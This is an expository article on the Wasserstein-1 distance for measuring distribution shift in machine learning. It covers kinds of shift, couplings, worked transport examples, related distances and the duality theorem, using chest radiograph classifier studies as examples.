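# The Wasserstein-1 Distance as a Measure of Distribution Shift: Couplings, Transport Cost and Robustness Certificates

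## What distribution shift is and what is needed to measure it

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the data used to build and test a statistical model and that of the data it is later used on. The Wasserstein-1 distance measures this difference as the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn the first distribution into the second. Machine learning researchers use it to compare datasets and to prove limits on how badly a model can perform on data that differ from its test data by no more than a stated amount.

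For example, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained an image classifier on radiographs from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States and then ran it on radiographs from Stanford Hospital. At NIH the classifier caught 42.4% of the cases of edema (fluid in the lungs). At Stanford, with the same decision threshold, it caught 0.8% (one case out of 121). It still scored a Stanford radiograph with edema higher than one without it about 83% of the time, but almost all the scores fell below the threshold that suited NIH.

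Models often lose some accuracy on external data. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a systematic review of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology, in which 81% were less accurate on such data. However, Chapagai and colleagues' classifier ranked cases better on radiographs from two hospitals in Hanoi than on those from NIH, perhaps because the Hanoi labels were cleaner.

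A hospital could use a single number for the size of such a change to compare candidate sites, or to raise an alarm when this month's images have moved too far from last year's. A more ambitious use is to guarantee a model's performance on new data. According to *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026), theoretical results in this area usually bound a model's error on new data by its error on the old data plus a measure of the shift. Someone who knows the old error and an upper limit on the shift can then calculate an upper limit on the new error before the model goes into service.

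For that purpose, a useful bound has to include both the size of the shift and how strongly the model's loss responds when the data move. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal representations of chest radiographs inside two public classifiers, in directions that each classifier's final layer ignores. The outputs stayed the same to about thirteen decimal places, so the shift did no harm, but a statistical monitor on the representations still raised an alarm in all six trials.

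### Distributions, samples and expected loss

A probability distribution assigns a probability to every event, with a total of one over all outcomes. In supervised learning, an outcome is a pair consisting of an input X, such as a radiograph, and a label Y, such as "edema" or "no edema". P is the reference distribution from which we measure the shift, usually that of the training or test data. Q is the shifted distribution of the data on which the model is later used.

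Most of the definitions use an invented example. Suppose a hospital grades its radiographs for blur, and the model's loss, a number measuring how wrong its output is, depends only on the grade.

| Grade | Probability under P | Probability under Q | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sharp) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1 (slightly blurred) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 (badly blurred) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The expected loss is the average loss with each outcome weighted by its probability. Under P it is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.23. Under Q it is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.34. The model is the same in both sums, and only the probabilities differ.

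A sample is a finite set of outcomes drawn from a distribution. Ten radiographs from P might include six sharp ones, three slightly blurred and one badly blurred, and the average loss on those ten would be 0.18 instead of 0.23. In practice, researchers see only samples from P and Q, such as the 720 Stanford radiographs that Chapagai and colleagues had. Part of any gap between two samples is due to chance.

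### Three kinds of shift

The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

Here P(Y | X) is the labelling rule, the probability of each label given the input. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sorts shifts by which factor changes, as most of the field does.

In *covariate shift*, the frequencies of the inputs change but the labelling rule stays fixed. The blur example is a covariate shift if a given radiograph would get the same label at either hospital. The tissue images used in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) provide a real example. They come from five hospitals, with different stains and three types of scanner, and each label records whether the image contains tumour. A new scanner changes the colours of an image but not the tissue,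 so the label stays the same.

In *label shift*, the frequency of the labels changes, but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) lists "prior probability shift" and "target shift" as other names for it. Edema appeared in 484 of 21,834 test radiographs at NIH (2.2%) and in 121 of 720 at Stanford (16.8%). Suppose that, at both hospitals, some visual sign appears in 60% of radiographs with edema and 5% of those without. By Bayes' rule, a radiograph with the sign then has a 21% chance of edema at NIH and a 71% chance at Stanford, so the best decision about the same radiograph differs between the hospitals.

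*Concept shift*, or concept drift, is a change in the labelling rule itself. The NIH labels came from text-mining of radiology reports and the Stanford labels from the consensus of three or five radiologists, so the same radiograph could count as edema under one procedure and not the other. Hospital staff routinely encounter all these kinds of shift. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* mentions new laboratory hardware, changes in disease prevalence and new treatment guidelines as reasons why predictions fail, roughly one cause for each kind of shift.

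Real cases tend to mix the kinds. Besides the differences in edema and in labelling, the Stanford patients were older (a median age of 62, against 48 at NIH) and more of their radiographs were front-to-back views (84%, against 38%), based on the 202 Stanford images for which Chapagai and colleagues had these records. The study does not isolate a cause for the fall from 42% to 1% in the share of edema cases caught, but label shift in edema alone cannot explain it. If edema radiographs had the same distribution at both hospitals, a fixed threshold would catch the same share of them however common edema was, apart from sampling noise. With 121 cases, the fall is too large to be sampling noise, so either the images of edema or the meaning of the label must have changed.

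The distinction matters for measurement because new data usually arrive without labels. Unlabelled radiographs reveal the distribution of inputs under Q but nothing directly about the labelling rule. Tasche points out that one cannot say anything meaningful about the new labels without some assumption about the nature of the shift. No distance computed on inputs alone can detect a pure concept shift.

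Concept shift is also hard to define. If the training hospital had never produced a badly blurred radiograph, the probability of edema given bad blur would have no definite value under P, and Chen and Xia show that the average disagreement between the old labelling rule and the new one could then take any value. Tasche avoids the problem by assuming that any event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q, but concedes that this assumption is rather strong. Chen and Xia instead pair old inputs with new ones, mostly nearby ones, using a smoothed version of the transport problem behind the Wasserstein-1 distance, and compare the labelling rules across the pairs. This method works even if the old and new inputs don't overlap.

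### Distances between points and the Lipschitz constant

Defining which inputs are near each other requires a distance between individual points. Three distances are common, all based on the differences between the two points' coordinates. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute differences. The l2 norm is the straight-line length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The maximum norm is the largest absolute difference. For example, if two three-pixel images have brightness values (10, 20, 30) and (13, 16, 30), the absolute differences are 3, 4 and 0, so the l1 distance is 7, the l2 distance is 5 and the maximum-norm distance is 4.

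The three norms differ much more on real images. Chapagai and colleagues resized every radiograph to 320 by 320 pixels, which is 102,400 pixels per image. Brightening every pixel by one unit moves the image by 102,400 in the l1 norm, 320 in the l2 norm and 1 in the maximum norm. Changing a single pixel by 100 units moves the image by 100 in all three. The overall brightening is therefore about a thousand times as large as the single-pixel change in the l1 norm, but only a hundredth as large in the maximum norm.

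The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest rate at which its value changes per unit of distance. Formally it is the smallest L for which

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y)

holds for every pair of points x and y, where d is the chosen distance. In the blur example, with the difference in grade as the distance, the loss rises by 0.1 from grade 0 to grade 1 and by 0.4 from grade 1 to grade 2. From grade 0 to grade 2 it rises by 0.5 over two units, a rate of 0.25. The Lipschitz constant is therefore 0.4. This is the quantity that Badea and colleagues' alarms left out, because it ties a movement of the data to a change in loss.

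The Lipschitz constant depends on both the function and the distance. The total brightness of a 320-by-320 image has constant 1 in the l1 norm and 102,400 in the maximum norm, so the constant and the shift must be measured in the same norm. A finite constant can also be large. Chen and Xia call the Lipschitz condition on the loss mild, and give the example of cross-entropy, a standard training loss for classifiers, when the model's output probabilities stay between a and 1 − a. Its constant with respect to the output is 1/a, which is 100 if a is 0.01 and 1,000 if a is 0.001. A loss that counts errors generally has no finite constant on continuous inputs, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision threshold, and the edema failure was a threshold failure of this kind.

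### Total variation and KL divergence

Two other common measures compare distributions without any distance between points. Total variation is the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to any one event. For a finite list of outcomes it equals half the l1 distance between the two lists of probabilities:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

In the blur example this is ½ (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.3. The event "the image is sharp" attains this value, since its probability is 0.5 under P and 0.2 under Q. The l1 distance here is between two lists of probabilities, whereas in the previous examples it was between two images. The literature uses the same name for both, so they are easy to confuse.

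Chapagai and colleagues used the same half-sum as a practical tool. They generated 50 random splits of the NIH patients into training and test sets and kept the one in which the frequencies of 14 findings differed least, with a half-sum of 0.0094 against 0.0296 for the worst. (Since one radiograph can show several findings, those frequencies do not add up to one, and the figure is not strictly a total variation.)

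The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x))

The KL divergence, KL(P‖Q), comes from information theory, where it measures the average extra code length needed to encode data from P with a code designed for Q. For the blur example it is 0.233 with natural logarithms, or about a third of a bit per image. KL(Q‖P) is 0.209, so the divergence is not symmetric and is not a distance in the mathematical sense. KL(P‖Q) is infinite when Q gives probability zero to something that can happen under P. Neither formula accounts for how far apart the outcomes are.

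### The history of the distance and its names

The study of transport cost is much older than machine learning. In 1781 the French mathematician Gaspard Monge asked how to carry earth from excavations to embankments at the least total cost. Monge's version sends all the earth at one spot to a single destination, which is sometimes impossible. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich allowed the mass at a point to be split among many destinations. Kantorovich (1942), in *On the Translocation of Masses*, defined the minimal work of moving one distribution into another and proposed that work as a metric. The note applies the idea to assigning railway shipments and levelling land, and does not mention Monge. According to Vershik, in *Kantorovich metric*, Kantorovich drew the connection in a later note. The problem helped lead Kantorovich to linear programming and so to a share of the 1975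 Nobel prize, as *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) recounts. In 1958 Kantorovich and Gennadii Rubinshtein tied the metric to functions with a bounded Lipschitz constant, hence the name Kantorovich–Rubinshtein metric. The name now in general use comes from Vaserstein (1969), which used the distance to study random processes in *Markov Processes over Denumerable Products of Spaces, Describing Large Systems of Automata*. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Wasserstein metric* entry, the phrase "Vasershtein distance" first appeared in Dobrushin (1970), in *Definition of random variables by conditional distributions*. The entry also credits the Italian statistician Corrado Gini with a special case in 1914. The mathematician Cédric Villani calls the terminology "very questionable" in a passage reprinted in *Why the 1-Wasserstein distance is the area between the two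 marginal CDFs* (2021). Computer scientists often say "earth mover's distance" instead, a name that Jorge Stolfi suggested in 1994. Rubner, Tomasi and Guibas (2000) adopted it in *The Earth Mover's Distance as a Metric for Image Retrieval* for comparing the colours and textures of pictures.

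## Defining the distance: couplings and the cheapest way to move probability

Kantorovich's version of Monge's problem, which lets the mass at one point go to several destinations, can be written as a small table. Take three points in the plane, A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0) and C = (1, 2). The l1 distance is 1 from A to B, 2 from B to C and 3 from A to C. Suppose the reference distribution P gives the three points probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while the shifted distribution Q gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. P has 0.3 more probability than Q at A, 0.3 less at C and the same amount at B.

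A coupling of P and Q is a table with a row for each starting point and a column for each destination. The entry in row A and column C is the amount of probability that moves from A to C, and the diagonal entries are the amounts that stay put. No entry can be negative. Each row must add up to the probability P assigns to that starting point, because all of that probability has to end up somewhere, and each column must add up to the probability Q assigns to that destination. These constraints leave four of the nine entries free, so P and Q have infinitely many couplings.

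The easiest one to write down is the independent coupling, which multiplies each row's probability by each column's:

| From \ to | A | B | C | Row sum (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| Column sum (Q) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |

The cost of a coupling is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by the distance it moves. Here that is 0.15 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.06 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.04 × 3 + 0.06 × 2 = 1.50. Much of this cost is unnecessary. For instance, the coupling moves 0.04 from C to A, although A already has too much probability and C too little. In total, it moves 0.71 of the probability when only 0.3 has to move.

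A cheaper coupling leaves everything in place except the surplus at A, which goes straight to C:

| From \ to | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| B | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

This costs 0.3 × 3 = 0.90. Moving the surplus from A to B, and an equal amount from B to C, costs 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 2, which is again 0.90:

| From \ to | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
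| B | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

No coupling has a lower transport cost. The coordinates of A, B and C sum to 0, 1 and 3, so the average sum is 0.9 under P and 1.8 under Q. Moving probability over some l1 distance raises its coordinate sum by at most that distance, so raising the average by 0.9 requires a transport cost of at least 0.9. The Wasserstein-1 distance between P and Q is therefore exactly 0.9.

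### The general formula

For any two distributions, the definition is

W1(P, Q) = inf ∫ d(x, y) dπ(x, y), with the infimum over all π in Π(P, Q).

Here d(x, y) is the ground cost, the distance from a starting point x to a destination y. π is a coupling, and Π(P, Q) is the set of all couplings of P and Q. The integral adds up distance times probability over all pairs, as the sum over the nine entries did. "Inf" is short for infimum, the greatest number that no coupling's cost falls below. It equals the minimum whenever some coupling reaches it.

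When P and Q are continuous, each single point has probability zero, so a table cannot describe a coupling. The coupling is instead a joint distribution of pairs (x, y). The row condition now requires that, for every region S, the pairs with x in S have total probability P(S), and the column condition requires the same for y and Q. W1 is the smallest possible expected value of d(X, Y) over random variables X with distribution P and Y with distribution Q. As Gabriel Peyré notes in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025), P and Q are fixed, and the minimization is only over how X and Y depend on each other.

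A W1 value means little unless the ground cost is known. *Separating Measures by Hyperplanes* (2026) allows any norm as the ground cost. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (Herceg and Antunes, 2026) uses the Euclidean norm, as does *Adaptive minimax multivariate L^1-deconvolution* (2026), which adds that the l1 distance would work equally well. In the three-point example, using the Euclidean norm reduces the distance from A to C from 3 to √5 (about 2.24) and lowers W1 to 0.67.

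A coupling of radiographs from NIH and Stanford matches each image at one hospital with comparable images at the other. The pairs are only a bookkeeping device, and don't imply that a patient at one hospital became a patient at the other. A similar misreading is possible when biologists use transport to compare cells sampled on different days. Each entry in their tables estimates how much of one cell type descends from another, but Peyré warns that it is not evidence that anyone observed the same cell twice.

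### Why the definition takes the minimum

A distance defined by a fixed choice of coupling would count unnecessary movement. If Q equals P in the three-point example, the independent coupling still moves probability between the points, at a transport cost of 1.14, even though the distance from P to itself should be zero. Peyré proves that, on a finite set of points, the independent coupling minimizes transport cost only if every coupling has the same cost.

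Under W1, probability that P and Q share never has to move. Puccetti and Rüschendorf, in *General construction and classes of explicit L1-optimal couplings*, call this the reduction principle. In the example, the shared part is the smaller of the two probabilities at each point, which is 0.2 at A, 0.3 at B and 0.2 at C. Removing it leaves an excess of 0.3 at A and a shortage of 0.3 at C, a distance of 3 away, so W1 is 0.3 × 3 = 0.90 with no further search. The principle follows from the triangle inequality for the ground cost. If some probability arrives at B while an equal amount leaves B, sending it directly to the final destination gives the same result, and the direct route is never longer.

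The principle is useful for gradual change. Suppose a hospital replaces some of its scanners, so that one image in ten now comes from a new distribution S and the other nine still come from P. The shared nine tenths can stay where they are, and W1 between P and the new mixture is exactly a tenth of W1(P, S).

### When a cheapest coupling exists and when the distance is finite

For finite tables, a minimum-cost coupling exists because the allowed tables form a closed and bounded set on which the cost varies continuously. For general distributions, Peyré proves existence under two conditions, which also appear in *L^∞ estimates in optimal mass transportation* (2015). The space must be complete and separable, like the space of real vectors of a given length. The cost must be lower semicontinuous, which means that the cost of a pair never exceeds the limit of the costs of pairs approaching it.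 The proof takes a sequence of couplings whose costs approach the greatest lower bound over all couplings. Almost all the probability of P and Q lies in a bounded region, so the couplings cannot lose probability to infinity, and a subsequence converges. Its limit is also a coupling, and lower semicontinuity ensures that the limit's cost is no higher than that bound, so it has minimum cost.

Any norm satisfies the condition on the cost, so the infimum in W1 is always a minimum. With an artificial cost, a minimum may not exist. Let P and Q both be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and let the cost be |x − y| when x ≠ y and 1 when x = y. Shifting all the mass to the right by a small amount δ, and wrapping the end around to the start, has total cost 2δ(1 − δ). This approaches zero as δ shrinks, but no coupling has a total cost of exactly zero.

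The minimum transport cost can be infinite. Let P put all its probability on 0, and let Q put probability 1/2 on 2, 1/4 on 4, 1/8 on 8 and so on. Only one coupling exists, since all the probability starts at 0, and each destination adds 1 to its cost, so the total is infinite. The usual remedy is to require finite first moments, meaning that the average distance to some fixed point x₀ is finite under both P and Q. Then even the independent coupling has a finite cost, because d(x, y) is at most d(x, x₀) + d(x₀, y). Data with a fixed range, such as pixel brightness, always meet this requirement. The requirement is sufficient for a finite W1 but not necessary. For example, if Q′ is the heavy-tailed Q above with every outcome raised by 1, neither Q nor Q′ has a finite first moment, but W1(Q, Q′) is at most 1.

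Rare, distant outcomes can dominate W1 even when both distributions have finite moments. Suppose P puts all its probability on 0, while Q puts probability 1/n on the number n and the rest on 0. Then W1 is (1/n) × n = 1 for every n. Yet for large n the two distributions are almost impossible to tell apart by sampling, and the average of any bounded continuous function under Q approaches its average under P, which is called weak convergence. Peyré shows that W1 goes to zero exactly when the distributions converge weakly and their first moments also converge. Here Q's first moment stays at 1 while P's is 0, so W1 does not go to zero. If raw data contains a few corrupted records, W1 computed from it may mostly measure the corruption.

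### Several couplings can be the cheapest

The two couplings of cost 0.90 are the ends of a continuous range. For any t between 0 and 0.3, the coupling that moves probability t from A to B, t from B to C, and 0.3 − t directly from A to C costs t + 2t + 3(0.3 − t) = 0.9. The costs are equal because, by the earlier argument about coordinate sums, a coupling costs exactly 0.9 whenever it moves no probability back towards A. The couplings in this range are the only ones with that property.

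Peyré gives a continuous version, often known as book-shifting. Let P be uniform on the interval from 0 to 2 and Q uniform on the interval from 1 to 3, and think of the probability mass as a row of books on a shelf. One can turn P into Q by sliding every book right by 1, or by leaving the books between 1 and 2 in place and moving those between 0 and 1 right by 2. The second plan moves half the mass twice as far, so both have a transport cost of 1.

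This matters to anyone who reads a coupling as an explanation of a shift. If A, B and C were three types of radiograph, one coupling would suggest that A had turned into C and B had stayed the same, and another would suggest that A had turned into B and B into C. Both couplings are optimal, so W1 can't distinguish between these explanations. The value 0.90 is well defined, but the explanation depends partly on which coupling the software returns.

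### Couplings and Monge's maps

A plan that obeys Monge's one-destination rule is called a map. The three-point example has exactly one. The 0.5 at A cannot split, so it must all go to C, where Q has mass 0.5. The 0.3 at B must then stay, and the 0.2 at C must go to A. The transport cost is 0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.10, which is more than twice the optimum and the highest of any coupling of P and Q.

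A map from P to Q does not always exist. If P puts all its probability on 0 and Q splits it equally between −1 and 1, a map from P to Q would have to send 0 to two places, which no map can do. A map from Q to P does exist, since it can send both points to 0, so Monge's version is not symmetric. A coupling allows splitting by giving each starting point its own distribution over destinations, which Puccetti and Rüschendorf call a transport kernel. In the direct coupling of the three-point example, the kernel at A keeps 40% of A's probability in place and sends 60% to C.

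Splitting is unnecessary when two samples have the same size and every point has equal weight. For ten old images and ten new ones, each with weight 1/10, some optimal coupling matches the images one to one. Samples of unequal size usually require some splitting, but only a limited amount. Peyré shows that for n starting points and m destinations, some optimal coupling has at most n + m − 1 positive entries. For the 21,834 NIH test radiographs and the 720 from Stanford, that means at most 22,553 pairs out of almost 16 million.

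The gap in cost disappears for continuous distributions. Peyré proves that, on a compact space, if P gives no single point positive probability, maps can come arbitrarily close to the minimum cost over all couplings, though possibly no map achieves it.

### Why W1 is a metric

A metric is a distance that is never negative, is zero only between identical objects, is the same in both directions, and is never longer than a detour through a third object. W1 has all four properties on distributions with finite first moments if the ground cost d is itself a metric.

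W1(P, Q) is never negative because d is never negative. If P = Q, the coupling that leaves everything in place has an average distance of zero, so W1(P, Q) = 0. Conversely, if W1(P, Q) = 0, an optimal coupling has an average distance of zero, so x = y with probability one and P = Q. W1 is also symmetric, because exchanging the rows and columns of any coupling of P and Q gives a coupling of Q and P with the same average distance.

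The last property is the triangle inequality, W1(P, Q) ≤ W1(P, M) + W1(M, Q) for any third distribution M. The usual proof glues two couplings together. Let π be a cheapest coupling of P and M, and ξ a cheapest coupling of M and Q. For finite distributions, the amount of probability that travels from x through y to z is

γ(x, y, z) = π(x, y) · ξ(y, z) / M(y),

with zero in place of the fraction where M(y) = 0. In words, all the probability that arrives at y mixes there, and then leaves in the proportions that ξ prescribes.

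Take M = (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) in the three-point example. Getting from P to M means moving 0.3 from A to B, at a cost of 0.3. Getting from M to Q means moving 0.3 from B to C, at a cost of 0.6. Half of the 0.6 at B came from A and half was there already, and half of it goes on to C. Gluing therefore produces four streams of 0.15 each through B: from A to B and on to C, from A to B to stay, from B to C, and from B to B. Leaving out the middle stop gives this coupling of P and Q:

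| From \ to | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| B | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The rows sum to P and the columns to Q, as required, and the transport cost is 0.15 × 1 + 0.15 × 3 + 0.15 × 2 = 0.90.

In general, gluing gives three random points X, Y and Z with distributions P, M and Q. The pair (X, Z) is one coupling of P and Q, perhaps not the cheapest, so

W1(P, Q) ≤ E d(X, Z) ≤ E d(X, Y) + E d(Y, Z) = W1(P, M) + W1(M, Q),

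where E stands for the expected value. The middle step is the ordinary triangle inequality for points. For continuous distributions the construction draws Y from M first, then draws X and Z independently from their conditional distributions given Y. *A Duality-Based Proof of the Triangle Inequality for the Wasserstein Distances* (2023) avoids gluing altogether and works from the dual formula for the distance, in the hope that another route might help with quantum versions of the distance, for which the inequality was an open question.

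If a hospital's images move by 0.1 each month, their distance from the training data after a year could be as much as 1.2, the limit set by the triangle inequality, or close to zero if later changes undo earlier ones. A monitor that compares each month with the one before would record 0.1 every month in either case, so a monitor meant to protect a model has to compare new data with the original P.

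### What the l1 cost adds: one coordinate at a time

The l1 distance is a sum over coordinates, and W1 inherits part of this structure. Write P₁, P₂ and so on for the distributions of the separate coordinates under P, and Q₁, Q₂ and so on for those under Q. Then

W1(P, Q) ≥ W1(P₁, Q₁) + W1(P₂, Q₂) + … .

The proof starts with a coupling of P and Q that has the smallest average distance. The first coordinates of its pairs form a coupling of P₁ and Q₁, so the average distance between them is at least W1(P₁, Q₁). The same argument works for the other coordinates, and adding up these bounds gives the inequality.

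In the three-point example, the horizontal coordinate equals 1 with probability 0.5 under P and 0.8 under Q, which gives a distance of 0.3. The vertical coordinate equals 2 with probability 0.2 under P and 0.5 under Q, which gives a distance of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. The two distances sum to 0.9, so the bound is exact here.

It is also exact when the coordinates are independent under both P and Q. Drawing each coordinate's pair of values independently from that coordinate's cheapest coupling then gives a coupling of P and Q whose cost is the sum of the coordinates' costs. *On the Use of the Kantorovich-Rubinstein Distance for Dimensionality Reduction* (2023) proves this for any ground cost that is a sum of bounded, lower semicontinuous distances on the separate parts.

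The equality also holds without independence if P and Q have the same copula, the part of a joint distribution that describes how the coordinates depend on each other, apart from their individual distributions. In the three-point example, the two coordinates are strongly dependent, but they rise together from A to B to C under both P and Q. Matching each coordinate's values in order, from lowest to highest, therefore gives a valid coupling of the joint distributions. The equality depends on using l1. *A remark on the optimal transport between two probability measures* (2013) shows that the coordinatewise coupling is in general no longer optimal when the exponent of the norm differs from that of the cost, as it does for W1 with Euclidean distance.

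The sum of the coordinatewise distances can be zero even when the dependence between coordinates changes. Let P put probability 1/2 on each of (0, 0) and (1, 1), and let Q put probability 1/2 on each of (0, 1) and (1, 0). Under both distributions, each coordinate is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the sum is zero. But each point in the support of P is at l1 distance 1 from each point in the support of Q, so every coupling moves probability an average distance of 1, and W1 = 1.

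Such a shift could be serious. Suppose the first coordinate records whether a radiograph has a text marker in its corner, and the second records whether the patient has edema. Under P the marker appears exactly on the edema cases, and under Q exactly on the others. A model that predicted edema from the marker would always be right under P and always wrong under Q, even though markers and edema would each be as common as before.

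The gap can grow with the number of coordinates. Consider images of 100 pixels, each either black (0) or white (1). An image is all black or all white with equal probability under P, while every pixel is an independent coin toss under Q. Each pixel is white half the time in both cases, so the coordinatewise sum is again zero, and a monitor that tracked each pixel separately would not detect the shift. The cheapest coupling pairs each random image with the nearer of the all-black and all-white images. This changes about 46 pixels on average, so W1 is about 46.

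For simple shifts, though, the coordinatewise bound is a quick way to find W1 exactly. If every 320-by-320 radiograph becomes one unit brighter at every pixel, the coordinatewise distances add up to 102,400. Pairing each image with its own brightened copy has the same transport cost, so W1 is 102,400.

### The Wasserstein ball, and how W1 differs from W2 and W∞

The Wasserstein ball of radius ε around P is the set of all distributions Q with W1(P, Q) ≤ ε. It describes a shift of limited size but unknown form. Herceg and Antunes use such a ball for machine-learned controllers trained in simulation. The ball is centred on the training distribution of disturbances and contains the real-world distributions that the controller should handle. The radius has the units of the ground cost, so a radius of 1 allows the three-point shift above, whose distance is 0.90, but a radius of 0.5 does not.

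W1 limits only the average movement. Two relatives use the same couplings but treat long moves more severely. W2 is the smallest root-mean-square distance:

W2(P, Q) = (inf ∫ d(x, y)² dπ(x, y))^(1/2).

Replacing the exponent 2 with any p ≥ 1 gives the general distance W_p. W∞ is the smallest r for which some coupling moves all the probability by at most r, ignoring sets of probability zero. For finite distributions, *On the computation of the infinity Wasserstein distance* (2025) defines W∞ as the longest movement in a transport plan, minimized over all plans.

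The couplings from the three-point example compare as follows:

| Coupling | Average distance | Root-mean-square distance | Longest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.50 | 1.91 | 3 |
| Directly from A to C | 0.90 | 1.64 | 3 |
| From A to B and from B to C | 0.90 | 1.22 | 2 |

The coupling in the bottom row has the lowest transport cost by all three measures, so W1 = 0.90, W2 ≈ 1.22 and W∞ = 2. The direct coupling has the same cost under W1 but a higher cost under W2 and W∞, because it makes one long move instead of two shorter ones. The reduction principle therefore fails for W2, since the optimal plan moves the probability at B that P and Q have in common.

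An average is never larger than the corresponding root mean square, which is never larger than the maximum, so W1 ≤ W2 ≤ W∞ for every pair of distributions. W_p increases with p, and in the example it is about 1.77 for p = 10 and 1.98 for p = 100, approaching W∞ = 2. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) shows that W_p always converges to W∞ as p grows. Because W1 ≤ W2 ≤ W∞, the W∞ ball of a given radius lies inside the W2 ball of that radius, which lies inside the W1 ball. A guarantee for the whole W1 ball is therefore the hardest of the three to prove.

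An example with images shows how much more the W1 ball contains than the W2 and W∞ balls of the same radius. Suppose P puts all its probability on one 320-by-320 radiograph, and a share s of the copies is brightened in the same way, moving each an l1 distance of 102,400. Then W1 is 102,400 × s, W2 is 102,400 × √s, and W∞ is 102,400 for any s above zero. At a radius of 100, the W1 ball allows this brightening in one copy in 1,024, the W2 ball in about one in a million, and the W∞ ball in none. All three balls allow one pixel to change by 100 units in every copy.

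As s shrinks to zero, so do W1 and W2, but W∞ does not change. On a space of bounded size, W2 is at most the square root of the product of W1 and the largest distance between two points, so a small W1 forces a small W2. No such bound holds for W∞. *L^∞ estimates in optimal mass transportation* notes that convergence in W∞, unlike convergence in W_p for finite p, is not equivalent to weak convergence on any space with more than one point.

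W∞ suits an attacker who may alter every input, but each one only slightly. Around a finite sample, the W∞ ball of radius ε contains the distributions obtained by moving each data point's probability a distance of at most ε. Changes between hospitals rarely have this form. A new scanner may alter a few images a lot and leave the rest unchanged, and a W∞ radius large enough to include those few would also allow equally large changes to every other image. The W1 radius needed to include them is proportional to the fraction of images altered, but the same radius also allows small changes to all the images, and any mixture of the two with the same average.

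## Computing the distance and proving the answer correct

In the three-point example, an argument about coordinate sums proved that no coupling has a transport cost below 0.90. Every pair of finite distributions has a proof of this kind, and the algorithms that find a minimum-cost coupling can produce the proof at the same time. This follows from linear programming, the theory of minimizing a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities.

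### The linear program

Suppose P gives positive probability to n points and Q to m points. The unknowns are the entries π(x, y) of the coupling table, and the problem is to

minimize Σ d(x, y) π(x, y)

subject to Σ_y π(x, y) = P(x) for every x, Σ_x π(x, y) = Q(y) for every y, and π(x, y) ≥ 0.

This program has nm unknowns and n + m equations. One equation is redundant because the row sums and the column sums both add up to one, so the three-point example has nine unknowns and five independent equations. For the NIH and Stanford radiographs, with almost 16 million pairs, the table of distances alone takes about 126 megabytes at eight bytes per entry. With 100,000 images on each side, it would take 80 gigabytes.

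### The dual problem

Every linear program has a dual, which in this case can be read as the pricing problem of a haulier who offers to do all the moving. The haulier charges f(x) per unit of probability collected at x and g(y) per unit delivered at y. The customer refuses if any route would be cheaper without the haulier, so the prices must satisfy f(x) + g(y) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair. The dual problem is to find the prices that maximize the haulier's income, Σ f(x) P(x) + Σ g(y) Q(y). It has only n + m unknowns, but nm constraints.

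The income can never exceed the cost of a coupling. Since the rows of π add up to P and the columns to Q,

Σ d(x, y) π(x, y) − Σ f(x) P(x) − Σ g(y) Q(y) = Σ π(x, y) [d(x, y) − f(x) − g(y)],

and no term on the right is negative. Peyré uses this identity to recognize an optimum. The gap is zero exactly when the coupling moves probability only between pairs whose combined price equals their distance. For finite problems, the strong duality theorem of linear programming guarantees that some coupling and some prices close the gap completely.

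### Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality

When the ground cost is a metric, a single function can replace the two price lists. Take any allowed prices f and g, and define

h(x) = min_y [d(x, y) − g(y)].

The price constraint implies that h(x) ≥ f(x). Choosing y = x in the minimum gives h(x) ≤ −g(x), so −h is at least as large as g. Charging h for collection and −h for delivery therefore brings in at least as much income as before. Also, moving x by some distance changes every d(x, y) by at most that distance, and so changes their minimum by no more, which means that h has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. In the other direction, any function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 gives allowed prices h and −h, because h(x) − h(y) ≤ d(x, y). It follows that

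W1(P, Q) = max (E_P h − E_Q h), over all h with Lipschitz constant at most 1,

where E_P h is the expected value of h under P. This is the theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinshtein. It also holds for continuous distributions with finite first moments. Since −h is allowed whenever h is, P and Q can trade places in the formula.

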